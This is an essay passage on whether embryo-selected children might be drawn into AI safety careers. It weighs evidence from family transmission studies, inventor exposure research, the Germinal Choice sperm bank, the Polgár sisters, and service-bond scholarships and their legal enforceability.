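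Parents who mention AI may not have safety research in mind. *The "Smarter" Babies of Silicon Valley*, an essay on the website of the psychologist Howard Gardner, says that some users of embryo selection expect their chosen embryos to save the world from AI and climate change, and suggests that they say so partly to justify themselves. Its example is Simone and Malcolm Collins, an American couple who campaign for higher birth rates. Malcolm Collins told Mother Jones that humanity must become much more intelligent or perish, because machines now challenge it to prove its worth. A child who grew up with that idea might try to outdo AI instead of making it safe.

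The worried families' effect on the whole group depends on their share of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of AI researchers from ordinary families and 40% of those from worried families do safety work. If half of all enhanced AI researchers come from worried families, the overall share in safety work is 25%. If a fifth do, it is 16%, and if one in fifty do, it is 10.6%, close to the 10% expected with no such families. The early-adopter argument therefore gets weaker as the technology gets cheaper and more ordinary families use it, and Benson-Tilsen wants everyone to have access to it.

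Hearing about AI at home could also make a child more interested in AI work of every kind. Suppose 50 of 1,000 enhanced children become researchers. Under the earlier assumptions, 20% of those researchers work on AI and 10% of that group choose safety, which gives one safety researcher and nine people in other AI work. If growing up in a family worried about AI raises the two shares to 60% and 40%, 12 work on safety and 18 do other AI work. The ratio of safety researchers to other AI researchers is much better, but twice as many people may be advancing capabilities. Something similar has happened among adults. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned early on that advanced AI could be dangerous, and their companies now build some of the most powerful systems in the world.

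### Why these families might be the wrong ones

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen takes seriously the opposite possibility, that enhanced children could feel drawn or pushed into reckless projects, including building AGI, because of their parents. There are good reasons to be cautious about enhancing a child, so the parents who go ahead may be unusually willing to ignore such reasons. They might be overconfident, hostile to regulation and too optimistic about technology. They might also be inclined to enlist their children in their own ideologies.

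This worry applies more to embryo editing than to embryo selection. Selection is legal in the United States and many Americans say they would use it, so using it today depends more on having money than on being willing to defy convention. American law effectively prohibits starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Parents who went abroad for one would be evading a safety rule, which would set a poor example for a future safety researcher.

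He also asks whether society could guide children who were far more intelligent than the adults around them. Teachers and campaigners have learned to persuade people within the usual range of ability. An exceptional child might find flaws in the standard explanation of why AI is dangerous before anyone could offer a better one. Adults would find it harder to notice when such a person was mistaken or lying, and to provide suitable friends and work. Someone who has always been more intelligent than everyone around them may also stop listening to advice.

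Benson-Tilsen has much larger gains in mind than selection offers today. A few extra IQ points leave nearly every child within the range that schools already teach. He also worries that enhanced people who grew up as a close community might share blind spots and enter the same field together, possibly AGI research. This could happen even with smaller gains. Conferences and friendships among the early families would help the children find peers, but would also make this outcome more likely.

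Critics of enhancement have cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who came from the same social world, as a warning. His parents, both law professors at Stanford, discussed utilitarian ethics at home. He became an effective altruist at university, made a fortune in cryptocurrency and gave millions to AI safety. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. He did great harm even though he had kept his family's interest in doing good. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but children may take up their parents' cause without learning the judgement to serve it well.

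### What children keep from their parents

No study has followed the children of people who worry about AI. The closest evidence comes from religion and politics, where researchers have compared parents and children for decades. In 2019 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,811 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. It published the results on religion in *U.S. Teens Take After Their Parents Religiously* (2020) and those on politics later.

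| Parent's affiliation | Teenagers who shared it |
|---|---|
| Evangelical Protestant | 80% |
| Catholic | 81% |
| Mainline Protestant | 55% |
| No religion | 86% |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 81% |
| Democratic or leaning Democratic | 89% |

These teenagers still lived at home, and a teenager can share a parent's religion without being as committed to it. Religion was very important to 43% of the parents but to only 24% of the teenagers. Many people also change their minds later. In Pew's *Religious Landscape Study* of 2023–24, which surveyed more than 36,000 American adults, 35% no longer had the religion they grew up in.

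Broad loyalties seem to pass down more easily than particular opinions. In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi drew on separate interviews with 1,669 American high school seniors and their parents. The correlation between parent and child was 0.47 for party loyalty, but only 0.13 on whether an elected communist should be allowed to take office and 0.05 on whether people should be free to make speeches against religion. The belief that AI might kill everyone is currently more like one of these opinions than like party loyalty, although a child in a close rationalist community might experience it as part of the family's identity.

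Parents who constantly talk about AI risk may not sway their child for long. Elias Dinas found in *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?* (2014) that children from highly political homes were more likely to adopt their parents' party, but also more likely to abandon it as young adults. These children grow up to care about politics, so they respond to the new arguments they meet at university and at work. A child who grew up discussing AI risk every day might likewise arrive at university well prepared to argue about it and come to disagree with their parents.

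Similarity between parents and children can also come from shared genes. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families*, Willoughby, Giannelis, Ludeke and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of genes and upbringing by studying 394 families, some with adopted children, after the children had turned 30. Both affected most of the attitudes they measured. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while upbringing had its largest effects on general political orientation and belief in equality. Parents' influence on their children's convictions can therefore last well into adulthood.

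Safety work is also a career, and parents pass on careers less reliably than beliefs. *The Jobs You're Most Likely to Inherit From Your Mother and Father* (2017), a New York Times analysis of decades of American survey data, found that working sons were 2.7 times as likely as other people to have their father's occupation, and working daughters 1.8 times as likely to have their mother's. If one person in 1,000 would otherwise enter safety work, even the higher multiple would raise that to fewer than 3 in 1,000.

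Adoption studies suggest that upbringing explains much of this inheritance. In *Why Do Entrepreneurial Parents Have Entrepreneurial Children?* (2015), Matthew Lindquist, Joeri Sol and Mirjam van Praag used Swedish records to compare the influence of adoptees' biological and adoptive parents. Having an entrepreneur as a parent made a person about 60% more likely to become one, and adoptive parents had about twice as much influence as biological parents. But those children had watched someone run a business. Most parents who fear AI do not work on it, so their children would hear about the fear at home without seeing anyone do the job.

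### Growing up among inventors

Parents can also influence which other adults a child gets to know. The largest study of this influence is *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019) by Bell, Chetty, Jaravel and colleagues. The economists linked American patent and tax records to trace the lives of 1.2 million inventors, including where they grew up and what their parents earned. Children of parents in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median.

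The researchers first checked whether ability could explain the gap, using the results of mathematics tests that children in New York City's public schools took at about age eight. Differences in these results accounted for less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Among children with top marks, those from rich families were still much more likely to hold a patent later.

Bell and colleagues then looked at exposure to invention through parents, parents' colleagues and neighbours. Children who grew up in areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, but this might be because families in such areas have more gifted children. They therefore compared narrow fields of technology. People who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and people from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were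 especially likely to patent in medical devices. This held even for people who later worked elsewhere. The children of inventors also tended to patent in exactly their parent's field, and much less often in closely related ones.

General ability cannot produce such a pattern, because it would help a person in any technical field. Genes could explain it only if they gave one child a talent for one kind of electronic circuit and another child a talent for a closely related kind, which is hard to believe. Girls were also more likely to invent in a particular field if women in their area had done so, while the number of male inventors in the field made no such difference. The researchers estimated that the gender gap in invention would fall by half if girls met as many female inventors as boys meet male ones.

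This is the best evidence that upbringing can affect which field a gifted child enters. The effect differs even between closely related fields, which is particularly encouraging because safety and capabilities research are closely related too, with similar training and often the same employers. Parents who know safety researchers could invite them to dinner, or find a teenager a summer project with one. A girl might especially benefit from knowing women in the field.

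The same evidence makes the San Francisco Bay Area a doubtful place to raise a safety researcher. The rationalists live there, but so do thousands of people who make AI more powerful, and a child is far more likely to meet the latter as neighbours, coaches and school friends' parents. If each group's influence is proportional to its size, an ordinary childhood there would send more gifted children into capabilities work than into safety. A family would have to choose its social circle deliberately to reverse this. Bell and colleagues could not tell whether exposure works through role models, information or useful contacts, so parents cannot know which of these to provide. The patent data also do not record inventors' motives.

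### The Repository for Germinal Choice

An earlier attempt to produce gifted children for the good of humanity began with Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for showing that X-rays cause mutations. In *Out of the Night* (1935), Muller proposed that women volunteer to conceive with sperm from outstanding men. He was then a committed socialist, and his examples of suitable fathers included Lenin as well as Newton and Leonardo da Vinci. He later called the idea "germinal choice". Couples would decide for themselves, and the sperm would stay frozen until long after the donor's death, so that people could judge his life without being swayed by fashion.

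In 1963 Muller met Robert Graham, a Californian who had become rich by developing plastic lenses for glasses, and the two began planning a sperm bank. They disagreed about which donors to choose. Muller wanted men who were intelligent, cooperative and altruistic, because he thought intelligence without concern for others would do humanity little good. Graham, a conservative, feared that the least intelligent people were having the most children, and he cared mainly about intellect and practical achievement. Muller withdrew his support and died in 1967. Graham went ahead with the bank and named it after Muller, despite protests from Muller's widow.

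The Repository for Germinal Choice opened in Escondido, California, in 1980. Graham first sought sperm from Nobel laureates in science. Several gave samples, but only William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor notorious for his views on race, publicly admitted it. None of their samples produced a child. Graham turned to younger scientists, then found that his customers also wanted donors who were tall, athletic and good-looking, so he recruited those as well. By the time the bank closed in 1999, two years after Graham's death, more than 200 children had been born through it.

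Graham did not help raise the children and could not direct their careers. The journalist David Plotz asked the families to come forward and learned about roughly 30 of the children for *The Genius Factory* (2005). Many were healthy and did well at school, and their interests varied widely. One who spoke publicly became an opera singer. The oldest were only in their early twenties when the book appeared, and nobody has since traced the whole group.

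The best known is Doron Blake, born in 1982. His mother, the psychologist Afton Blake, let reporters follow him from infancy. He tested at an IQ of about 180 and won a place at Phillips Exeter, a leading American boarding school. At Reed College in Oregon he studied comparative religion instead of science, and he hoped to become a teacher. "It was a screwed-up idea, making genius people," he told Plotz. He said his high IQ had not made him good or happy, and that children needed a loving family that didn't pressure them. He thought people came to see him expecting great achievements, and that he had none to show them.

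Blake's case shows that a gifted child can know exactly why others wanted him to exist and still choose a different life, but it doesn't show how common this is. Publicity shaped his childhood in a way few others experienced, and many of the Repository's families kept the donor a secret, so their children could neither accept nor reject the founder's purpose.

The other children provide little evidence about careers. Their mothers had sought out an unusual sperm bank and may have been ambitious for them in other ways. The families who replied to a journalist may also differ from those who didn't. Nobody compared the children with those of similar mothers and ordinary donors. The group is also too small to show much. If 1% of people become research scientists and the Repository tripled that rate, the expected number among 30 children would still be only 0.9.

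The bank's history shows that the people who promote selection may not control which traits are chosen. The bank dropped Muller's goal of altruism when his partner took over, and Graham had to compromise between his interest in genius and what customers liked. Any group that promotes embryo selection in the hope of producing safety researchers would also depend on its customers' preferences.

### The Polgár sisters

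László Polgár, a Hungarian teacher and psychologist, relied entirely on upbringing. He had studied the lives of several hundred eminent people and concluded that early, intensive specialisation had made them eminent. He believed that any healthy child could become a genius, and in the 1960s he looked for a wife who would help him prove it. Klara, a teacher from Soviet Ukraine, agreed. They had three daughters: Susan in 1969, Sofia in 1974 and Judit in 1976.

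The parents had considered mathematics for Susan, but she found a chess set at home when she was about four and liked it. Chess suited her father's plan because results and ratings would show clearly whether his methods worked. The parents fought the Hungarian authorities for permission to teach the girls at home. The sisters studied chess for hours every day, alongside languages and other subjects, and their father brought in strong players to coach them. He described the method in *Bring Up Genius!* (1989).

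All three became remarkable players. Susan earned the grandmaster title in 1991 and became women's world champion in 1996. At 14, Sofia won a tournament in Rome with 8.5 points out of 9 against a field that included several grandmasters. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, younger than anyone before her, and later ranked eighth in the world among men and women.

Three champions in one family could hardly be an accident, and few people think the sisters would have reached this level without the training. But they inherited their genes from two intelligent and determined parents, so their success doesn't show that any healthy child would have done as well. Their results also differed widely despite a similar upbringing. Judit's highest rating was 2735, Susan's 2577 and Sofia's 2505. Under the rating formula, Judit at her best would be expected to score about 79% against Sofia at hers.

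According to *The Grandmaster Experiment*, a 2005 article in Psychology Today, the Dutch chess patron Joop van Oosterom offered to pay for Polgár to adopt three boys from a poor country and train them the same way. This would have provided a comparison, but Klara talked her husband out of it. Other parents have since tried to raise prodigies, but those whose children fail rarely write books about it, so nobody knows how often the method works.

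Chess is also unusually easy to train for, because the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies and found that practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, but less than 1% in professions. Practice in a profession is harder to measure, which may explain part of the gap. Alignment is closer to a profession than to chess, because researchers cannot lose to a superhuman AI thousands of times and learn from each loss.

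Parents could still follow Polgár's example by teaching a gifted child advanced mathematics and programming from an early age. If it worked, the child would have skills that both safety institutes and AI companies want, and the training would not favour either. Polgár did not face this problem because chess skill has few uses beyond playing and teaching, although a player can also quit. His daughter Sofia largely gave up competition as an adult and turned to art.

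## Scholarships that carry an obligation

A funder who pays for a student's degree can have the student agree to a charge for choosing another career, which parents cannot impose on a grown child. Governments have used such agreements for decades to staff rural clinics, poor schools and their own ministries. Nobody seems to have proposed in detail a scholarship that would commit enhanced people to safety work, so the evidence on how one might turn out comes from those older schemes.

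### Four ways to pay for a degree

The simplest award is a grant without conditions. A donor or university picks the students and pays their costs, and a student who moves from alignment to finance keeps the money. The grant therefore appeals to almost anyone who qualifies, including people with no interest in the donor's cause. It can still influence careers, because graduates without debts can afford to earn less. Rothstein and Rouse's *Constrained After College* studied a highly selective American university that replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. It found that debt led graduates to choose jobs with substantially higher salaries and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest work. Grants without conditions might therefore help safety institutes and other employers that pay modestly.

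The Hertz Fellowship, from an American charity called the Hertz Foundation, funds up to five years of doctoral study in applied science, mathematics or engineering, and is worth up to $250,000. To receive it, students must make a moral, non-binding commitment to offer their skills to the United States in a national emergency, according to the foundation's *Who can apply*. The foundation does not define an emergency. Fellows decide for themselves whether the country faces one and whether they can help, and those who never help owe no money.

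Such a pledge probably deters few applicants, so the foundation tries to choose people who already want to do good. Personal contact may have steered its fellows more than the pledge did. In the 1970s and 1980s, the physicist Lowell Wood interviewed applicants for the foundation and recruited several fellows to his weapons group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

A service bond makes the obligation enforceable. The student signs it before or during the degree, and a government, charity or employer pays the tuition and often living costs. After graduating, the student must find a job that the funder approves, start it by a deadline and stay for an agreed number of years. Anyone who leaves early must repay the money, often with interest and sometimes with a penalty. Bonds attract people who expect to do the work anyway, people who cannot otherwise afford the degree, and people who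 misjudge what they will want in five years.

Under loan forgiveness, the student borrows in the ordinary way and makes no commitment up front. The American government's Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme cancels the rest of a federal student loan after the borrower has made 120 monthly payments while working for a government or a qualifying charity. Someone who leaves after nine years and never returns still owes the balance. The programme suits graduates with large debts who already know what the job pays. It would offer little to many future AI researchers, because American universities usually pay doctoral students in computer science a stipend and charge them no tuition.

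| Design | Who pays | When the student commits | Cost of leaving | Whom it attracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant without conditions | Donor or university | Never | None | Almost anyone eligible |
| Moral pledge | Donor | Before the award starts | No money | People who share the aim or don't mind the promise |
| Service bond | Government, charity or employer | Before or during the degree | Repayment, often with interest or a penalty | People who want the work or need the money |
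| Loan forgiven after service | Student, then whoever forgives the loan | After graduating | The remaining debt | Graduates with large debts |

A bond and a forgiven loan can look alike. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) describes loans that a student may repay in either money or service, where the lender has no preference. The funder of a bond wants the service, so it usually sets a higher penalty for leaving.

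### When a bonded graduate stays

Suppose a graduate owes T years of service. Staying brings T·w_s in pay, where w_s is the yearly safety salary, plus T·v, where v is the value in dollars that the person places on a year of the mission. Leaving at once brings T·w_o, where w_o is the outside salary, minus B, the cost of breaking the bond. The person stays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which gives this condition:

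B + T·v ≥ T·(w_o − w_s)

Suppose B is $300,000, T is three years, and an AI company pays $400,000 a year more than a safety institute. Leaving would bring an extra $1.2 million in salary over the three years, less the $300,000 bond, so a person stays only if the mission is worth at least $900,000 to them, or $300,000 a year. Without the bond, the threshold would be $400,000 a year. The bond therefore changes the decision only for people whose v is between $300,000 and $400,000.

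If the pay gap were only $100,000 a year, the same bond would hold even someone who cared nothing for the mission.

A penalty of $300,000 is realistic. The National Health Service Corps, an American programme, pays for medical training in return for work where doctors are scarce. By statute, the government can recover this amount from a scholar who leaves:

A = 3φ(t − s)/t

Here φ is the scholarship plus interest, t is the number of months owed and s is the number served. A doctor who owed 36 months and whose scholarship and interest came to $100,000 would pay $300,000 for leaving immediately, or $200,000 for leaving after a year. Under other bonds, people owe the full sum until their last day of service, which affects who stays.

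| Years still owed | Lowest v for staying if the penalty shrinks with service | Lowest v for staying if the full $300,000 remains due |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

A fixed penalty keeps more people from leaving in their last year, but it is hardest on someone who has nearly finished and has a good reason to leave.

A rival employer can also pay B. If an AI company adds $300,000 to its offer, the graduate again needs a v of $400,000 to stay. Income tax would make the bonus more expensive, but it would still be modest compared with the extra $1.2 million the company is already willing to pay over three years. The funder would at least get its money back, and a penalty of three times the scholarship could pay for training three more students.

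### A lottery at a law school

People respond to more than the sums involved. *Educational debt burden and career choice* (Field, 2009) reports an experiment in which New York University's law school assigned two aid packages to admitted students by lottery. In one, the student borrowed the tuition, and the school repaid the loan if the student worked in public interest law, such as legal aid for the poor. In the other, the school paid the tuition at once, and the student had to pay it back if they took any other kind of job. The packages were worth the same, so a student who cared only about money would have had no reason to prefer either.

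Students whose tuition the school had paid were 36 to 45% more likely to take jobs in public interest law than students who had borrowed. For example, if 20 in every 100 borrowers took such jobs, 27 to 29 in every 100 students with paid tuition would. Among students who learned which package they would get before enrolling, those offered paid tuition were also twice as likely to enrol. Field attributes the difference to a psychological burden of being in debt.

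The experiment in effect compared a service bond with a forgiven loan. Because the lottery assigned the packages, the keener students could not have sorted themselves into one group, so this is the best evidence that an award's design can change careers. The experiment did not compare either package with an unconditional grant. Dislike of debt may also matter less to enhanced people, since a family that can spend $50,000 on embryo screening can often pay for university too.

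### Doctors and teachers

Many more people have signed bonds in health care. Bärnighausen and Bloom reviewed 43 studies, 34 of them American, of programmes that paid health workers to serve in areas with too few of them. Across 25 programmes, 71% of the participants who were available to serve had served or were serving, with a margin of error from 60 to 80%. Individual programmes ranged from 33% to 100%. People who left had to repay anywhere from half the money without interest to three times the loan with interest. The rate was 67% in programmes that let people buy their way out and 84% in those that didn't, but only four programmes ruled out buying out, and the difference could be due to chance.

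Many bonded doctors moved away once their obligation ended. In six of seven studies, they were less likely than other doctors to remain in the same area. *Medical education interventions influencing physician distribution into underserved communities*, a later review, cites an American study in which only 14% of bonded doctors expected to stay at their assigned practice for more than five years, while 70% of the other doctors intended to keep working in underserved areas for that long. Yet Bärnighausen and Bloom found that bonded doctors were more likely than others to work in any underserved area in 11 of the 13 studies that measured this. *A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors* reports that Japanese doctors who had owed nine years of service in their home region were 4.2 times as likely as other doctors to work in rural areas after those years ended.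 A bonded safety researcher might similarly leave the first institute but stay in the field.

These comparisons probably make the bonds look more effective than they are. Students who volunteer to work in a poor district may have wanted such work already. The studies that compared bonded doctors with others also counted only people who had served, and left out those who paid to get out of their bond. Bärnighausen and Bloom conclude that the evidence cannot show whether the programmes increased the supply of health workers. They excluded incentives for research jobs from their review because medical researchers commonly have very different motives from people who treat patients. AI safety researchers may have more in common with the medical researchers.

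Scholarships that require service can be an expensive way to recruit people, because some recipients would have done the work anyway. If a foundation gives 100 students $100,000 each and 71 of them do safety work, but 60 would have done it without the scholarship, the foundation has added 11 people. Even if the other 29 students repay everything, the foundation has spent about $645,000 per person added.

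American TEACH Grants have a much worse record than the medical bonds. They give trainee teachers up to $4,000 a year in return for teaching a shortage subject for four years in a school that serves poor families, within eight years of finishing the course. Otherwise the grant becomes a loan, with interest from the day of each payment. When they first received the money, 89% of recipients thought they were very likely to meet the terms, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The Congressional Research Service's *Teacher Education Assistance for College and Higher Education (TEACH) Grants* (2024) reports that by July 2016, grants had become loans for 63% of the recipients whose eight years began before July 2014.

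According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Report to Congress on the Teacher Education Assistance for College and Higher Education* (2019), government officials in 2008 predicted an even higher failure rate, 80%, partly because many teachers quit early in their careers and partly because some students would take the money without intending to serve.

Many of the people who lost their grants were teaching. In a survey, 39% of them said they had taught in jobs that did not qualify. Some had worked in a school that lost its official status as serving poor families. Paperwork caused many of the other losses. Of the recipients whose grants became loans since September 2013, 75% had failed to send in a yearly certificate, and the *TEACH Grant Issue Paper* (2019) notes that 32% of those surveyed had already met the teaching requirement or thought they probably would. The department began to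 reverse some conversions in 2019, and Congress made the right to reconsideration permanent in 2021. Officials still expect 52% of those who received a grant in 2025 to fail to meet its conditions.

The condition for staying explains part of this. An undergraduate can receive at most $16,000 and owes four years of teaching in return, so the bond is worth at most $4,000 a year before interest. If a richer school offers a teacher $5,000 a year more, the teacher gains by leaving unless they value teaching poor children at $1,000 a year or more.

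Scholarships offered early in a degree can change more careers than those offered late, which mainly pay people for a choice they have already made. But more of the early recipients will fail to meet their obligation. Students can accept a TEACH Grant in their first year of university. The Congressional Research Service notes that an offer at that stage may attract people who had never considered teaching, but that they may also lack a strong commitment to it. The Robert Noyce scholarship, for future science and mathematics teachers, starts in the third year and pays $10,000 a year. Among recipients who had had at least two years to find a post, 90% were teaching in districts that needed them, but research on the scholarship suggests that it mostly selects people who had already decided to teach.

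### Singapore and its bond-breakers

Scholarship bonds lead to some of the best careers in Singapore. The Public Service Commission sends outstanding school-leavers to leading universities abroad, and they then work for the government for up to six years. Those who leave early must repay the cost with interest, and relatives or family friends usually sign as guarantors. Many scholars have risen to the top of the civil service, and several have become ministers. Because the government keeps senior salaries competitive with private ones, a talented scholar gives up less pay by staying than an American teacher or a safety researcher would.

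Some scholars still left, and private employers bought out some of their bonds. In the late 1990s the Economic Development Board, a government agency that also gave scholarships, began naming bond-breakers in public. Chng Hee Kok, a member of parliament for the ruling party, thought this too harsh, because a scholar who paid the agreed damages had done what the contract required. The Board's chairman, Philip Yeo, saw bond-breaking as a moral failure and said Chng should resign. Defenders of the policy argued that money could not replace the official the country had lost, or give the scholarship to the student who had missed out on it.

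Publicly naming scholars who break their obligation is a deterrent even when a rich rival employer would reimburse them for damages, because the employer cannot compensate them for a lost reputation. But using it for safety work would be risky. A student who fears disgrace at 25 for a decision made at 18 may refuse the award, and the most independent-minded students are perhaps the most likely to refuse.

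Bonds can also keep people in research after they have lost interest in it. A*STAR, Singapore's science agency, pays for degrees up to the doctorate in return for years of work in research. In 2015 one of its scientists, Eng Kai Er, said publicly that she no longer cared for science and would rather work in the arts, but that leaving would cost her more than S$700,000. While serving out her bond, she gave part of her salary to artists through what she called the No Star Arts Grant. Losing interest would matter more in alignment research than in a rural clinic, where a reluctant doctor still treats patients. The hope for enhanced people is that they will have original ideas, which a contract can't compel, so a reluctant alignment researcher may produce nothing useful.

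### CyberCorps and the hiring freeze

The existing scholarship obligation closest to AI safety is that of the American CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which trains people to protect government computer systems. The National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) records that the programme began with 31 students in 2001 and had enrolled 6,146 by October 2025. It pays for up to three years of study. Oregon State University's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service* lists yearly stipends of $27,000 for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students, on top of tuition. Graduates must start an approved job within 18 months and work for as long as they held the scholarship. The programme aims to place at least 70% of them in the federal executive branch. Those who do not complete their service must repay the award.

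In 2025 the federal government cut its workforce and stopped much of its hiring. From February, agencies including NASA withdrew job offers from CyberCorps graduates, as Defense One (2025) reported. The National Security Agency, which had hired 846 of the programme's graduates since 2001, was under a hiring freeze that the Pentagon ordered in February, according to a senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand. Students had studied what the government asked them to, but their contracts did not oblige any agency to employ them, and some faced six-figure debts.

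The condition for staying assumes that the job exists, so it doesn't apply to graduates without an approved job. They owe B no matter how much they value the mission.

Officials then softened the terms. During the government shutdown that autumn, the Office of Personnel Management, which helps run the programme, planned a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time to find jobs, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs after shutdown ends*. The office told MeriTalk, a news site, that it had not yet required any scholar to repay and that some state and local jobs would count toward the obligation. The National Science Foundation paused new enrolments that autumn and resumed them in January 2026.

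Hiring has partly recovered. CISA, the agency that leads the defence of civilian government networks, invited CyberCorps graduates to apply for full-time jobs (*Scholarship for Service (SFS) Post Grad*). In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency was rebuilding its staff after the previous year's cuts, but not all of the recruits came from CyberCorps (*CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A student who graduated in May 2025 had until about November 2026 to start an approved job, unless officials granted an extension. Nobody has published a count of how many in that class did so.

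The programme is now called CyberAICorps, and its subjects include the security and resilience of AI systems. The National Science Foundation announced the first grants under the new name in 2026 (*NSF announces first awards to advance AI and cybersecurity education and workforce development*). Protecting an AI system from tampering overlaps with safety work, but it is not alignment research.

Graduates of a privately funded AI safety scholarship with a work obligation would face a greater risk than CyberCorps graduates of finding no qualifying job, because a few donors pay for much of the field. If one of them withdrew, institutes might stop hiring just as a class of scholarship students graduated. CyberCorps allows extensions, and waivers for extreme hardship, but it does not automatically release graduates when no approved employer will hire them. A safety funder could add that release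 and bear the risk itself, which seems right because it knows more about next year's budgets than an 18-year-old does.

### What courts will enforce

Courts in the United States, England and Singapore generally will not order a person to do a job, and forced-labour law limits what a funder could demand. In practice, a bond lets the funder claim money, and judges may refuse to enforce the full sum. American courts usually uphold damages fixed in advance if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, but they strike down penalties. Since the Supreme Court decided *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the funder's legitimate interest in having the obligation met. Singapore's highest court kept the older test, whether the sum is a genuine estimate of the loss, in *Denka Advantech v Seraya Energy* (2020).

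A contract to repay the scholarship with ordinary interest would probably pass any of these tests. The National Health Service Corps can demand three times the award because Congress wrote that formula into law. A private foundation that copied the formula would have to explain how a researcher's departure had cost it three times what it spent, and might recover only the original award.

An institute that paid for its own future staff to study would have even less freedom. California, where many AI safety organisations work, has banned most new contracts since January 2026 that make workers pay an employer if they leave. It still allows some agreements on tuition for qualifications that are useful elsewhere.

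Many students choose a university before they turn 18. In American and English law, a minor can usually back out of a contract, although a court may make the minor pay a reasonable price for necessities, which can include education. English courts also enforce training contracts against minors if the terms as a whole benefit them. In *De Francesco v Barnum* (1890), a deed tied a 14-year-old girl to a dancing master for seven years. He had no duty to find her work and could stop her from performing for anyone else. The court found the terms too one-sided to enforce.

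In 1971 a Malaysian court heard the case of a teacher who had signed a five-year bond as a minor and left after nearly four years. It ruled the contract void but treated his training as a necessity and ordered him to repay part of the cost. Parliament changed the law in 1976 so that scholars can no longer escape a government scholarship agreement on the ground that they were minors when they signed it.

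Parents cannot promise an adult child's labour, but they can guarantee repayment of the scholarship. If the child then left safety work, the parents would owe the money, on top of any disappointment they felt. A funder can avoid adding to the pressure on the student to stay by waiting until the student is an adult and refusing family guarantees.

### Certifying safety work

Every bond needs someone to decide which jobs count, and people have reason to fight for that power. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Education adopted a rule that would have let it exclude employers from Public Service Loan Forgiveness if it judged that they had a "substantial illegal purpose". Critics feared that officials would use the rule against organisations the administration disliked. Court rulings kept the existing rules in place (Leff, 2026, *Judges block Trump effort to narrow public service loan forgiveness*).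 The administration dropped its appeals in October 2026 (Newhouse, 2026, *The legal fight over the public service student loan forgiveness overhaul may be over*).

The existing rule is easy to apply because it depends mostly on whether the employer is a government body or a charity. But it would give odd results for AI safety. OpenAI was a charity when its researchers built the first GPT model in 2018, so their jobs would have qualified, while a job studying deception in AI models at a commercial company today would not.

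A panel could judge each job by its content instead, but the same research can serve both safety and product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and later helped turn language models into popular products. A panel would probably have certified that work in 2017 but might have split over it in 2023. Whoever chose the panel could also reward one school of thought, and a student with a $300,000 bond would have a strong reason not to question it.

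A safety researcher at an AI company may conclude that a model is too dangerous to release and want to resign in protest. If the bond counts only time spent in an approved job, the researcher would have to find another one quickly or pay a penalty for acting on the concern that the scholarship was meant to encourage. A sensible contract would pause the obligation after such a resignation, but someone would then have to judge whether the protest was sincere.

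The field may also change while the student is training. Someone who signs at 18, finishes a doctorate at 27 and owes three years would be bound until 30. Teachers faced a smaller version of this problem when their subject dropped off the shortage list during their degree. Since 2008, TEACH Grants have allowed them to serve in the subject that was on the list when they applied. The same rule would protect students training for AI safety work, but the funder might pay for three years of work that AI systems already did better. Updating the list of qualifying work each year would keep the work relevant but leave students unsure what they had agreed to.

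The Hertz approach avoids most of these problems by letting each person decide what the promise requires. It gives the funder no control, but someone who understands the field at 30 may judge its needs better than a funder writing a contract 12 years earlier could.

A funder could also wait until people finish their doctorates and then pay them an extra $100,000 for each year of safety work. In the earlier example, this would cut the yearly pay gap from $400,000 to $300,000, so the threshold for v would be the same as under the $300,000 bond. The funder would not need to sue graduates who left. The drawback is that the funder would pay everyone who served, including those who would have done the work for less.

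### Awards only for enhanced people

Few of the ablest students would qualify for a scholarship reserved for enhanced people. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and without selection roughly 4,900 of them would be expected to have an IQ above 145. If the 10,000 selected children in the earlier example were all born in one year, only about 35 would be above that level, so the scholarship would exclude more than 99% of the students in that range.

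The funder would also have trouble checking who was eligible. There is no public register, and parents may have lost the embryo report or never told the child about it. A DNA test cannot show whether anyone chose the embryo, because a genome can also have a high score by chance. School results and a sample of the applicant's research would be much better evidence of their promise than a prediction made before birth.

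Awards reserved for enhanced people would be hard to defend as fair. At present prices, they would mostly go to children whose parents could afford IVF and screening, and an equally gifted child from a poorer family could not become eligible. Recipients would also know that somebody expected something particular from them in return for their existence. Doron Blake, who grew up as a famous child of the Repository for Germinal Choice, later described that burden.

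The law could also be an obstacle. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 does not generally cover scholarships, but it restricts employers, so it might apply to an award that led straight to a job. The Hertz Foundation already promises not to discriminate based on genetic information. A safety scholarship could adopt the same rule and choose students by their work, so that enhanced applicants would compete on the same terms as everyone else.

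## Recruitment by safety organisations and competition from AI companies

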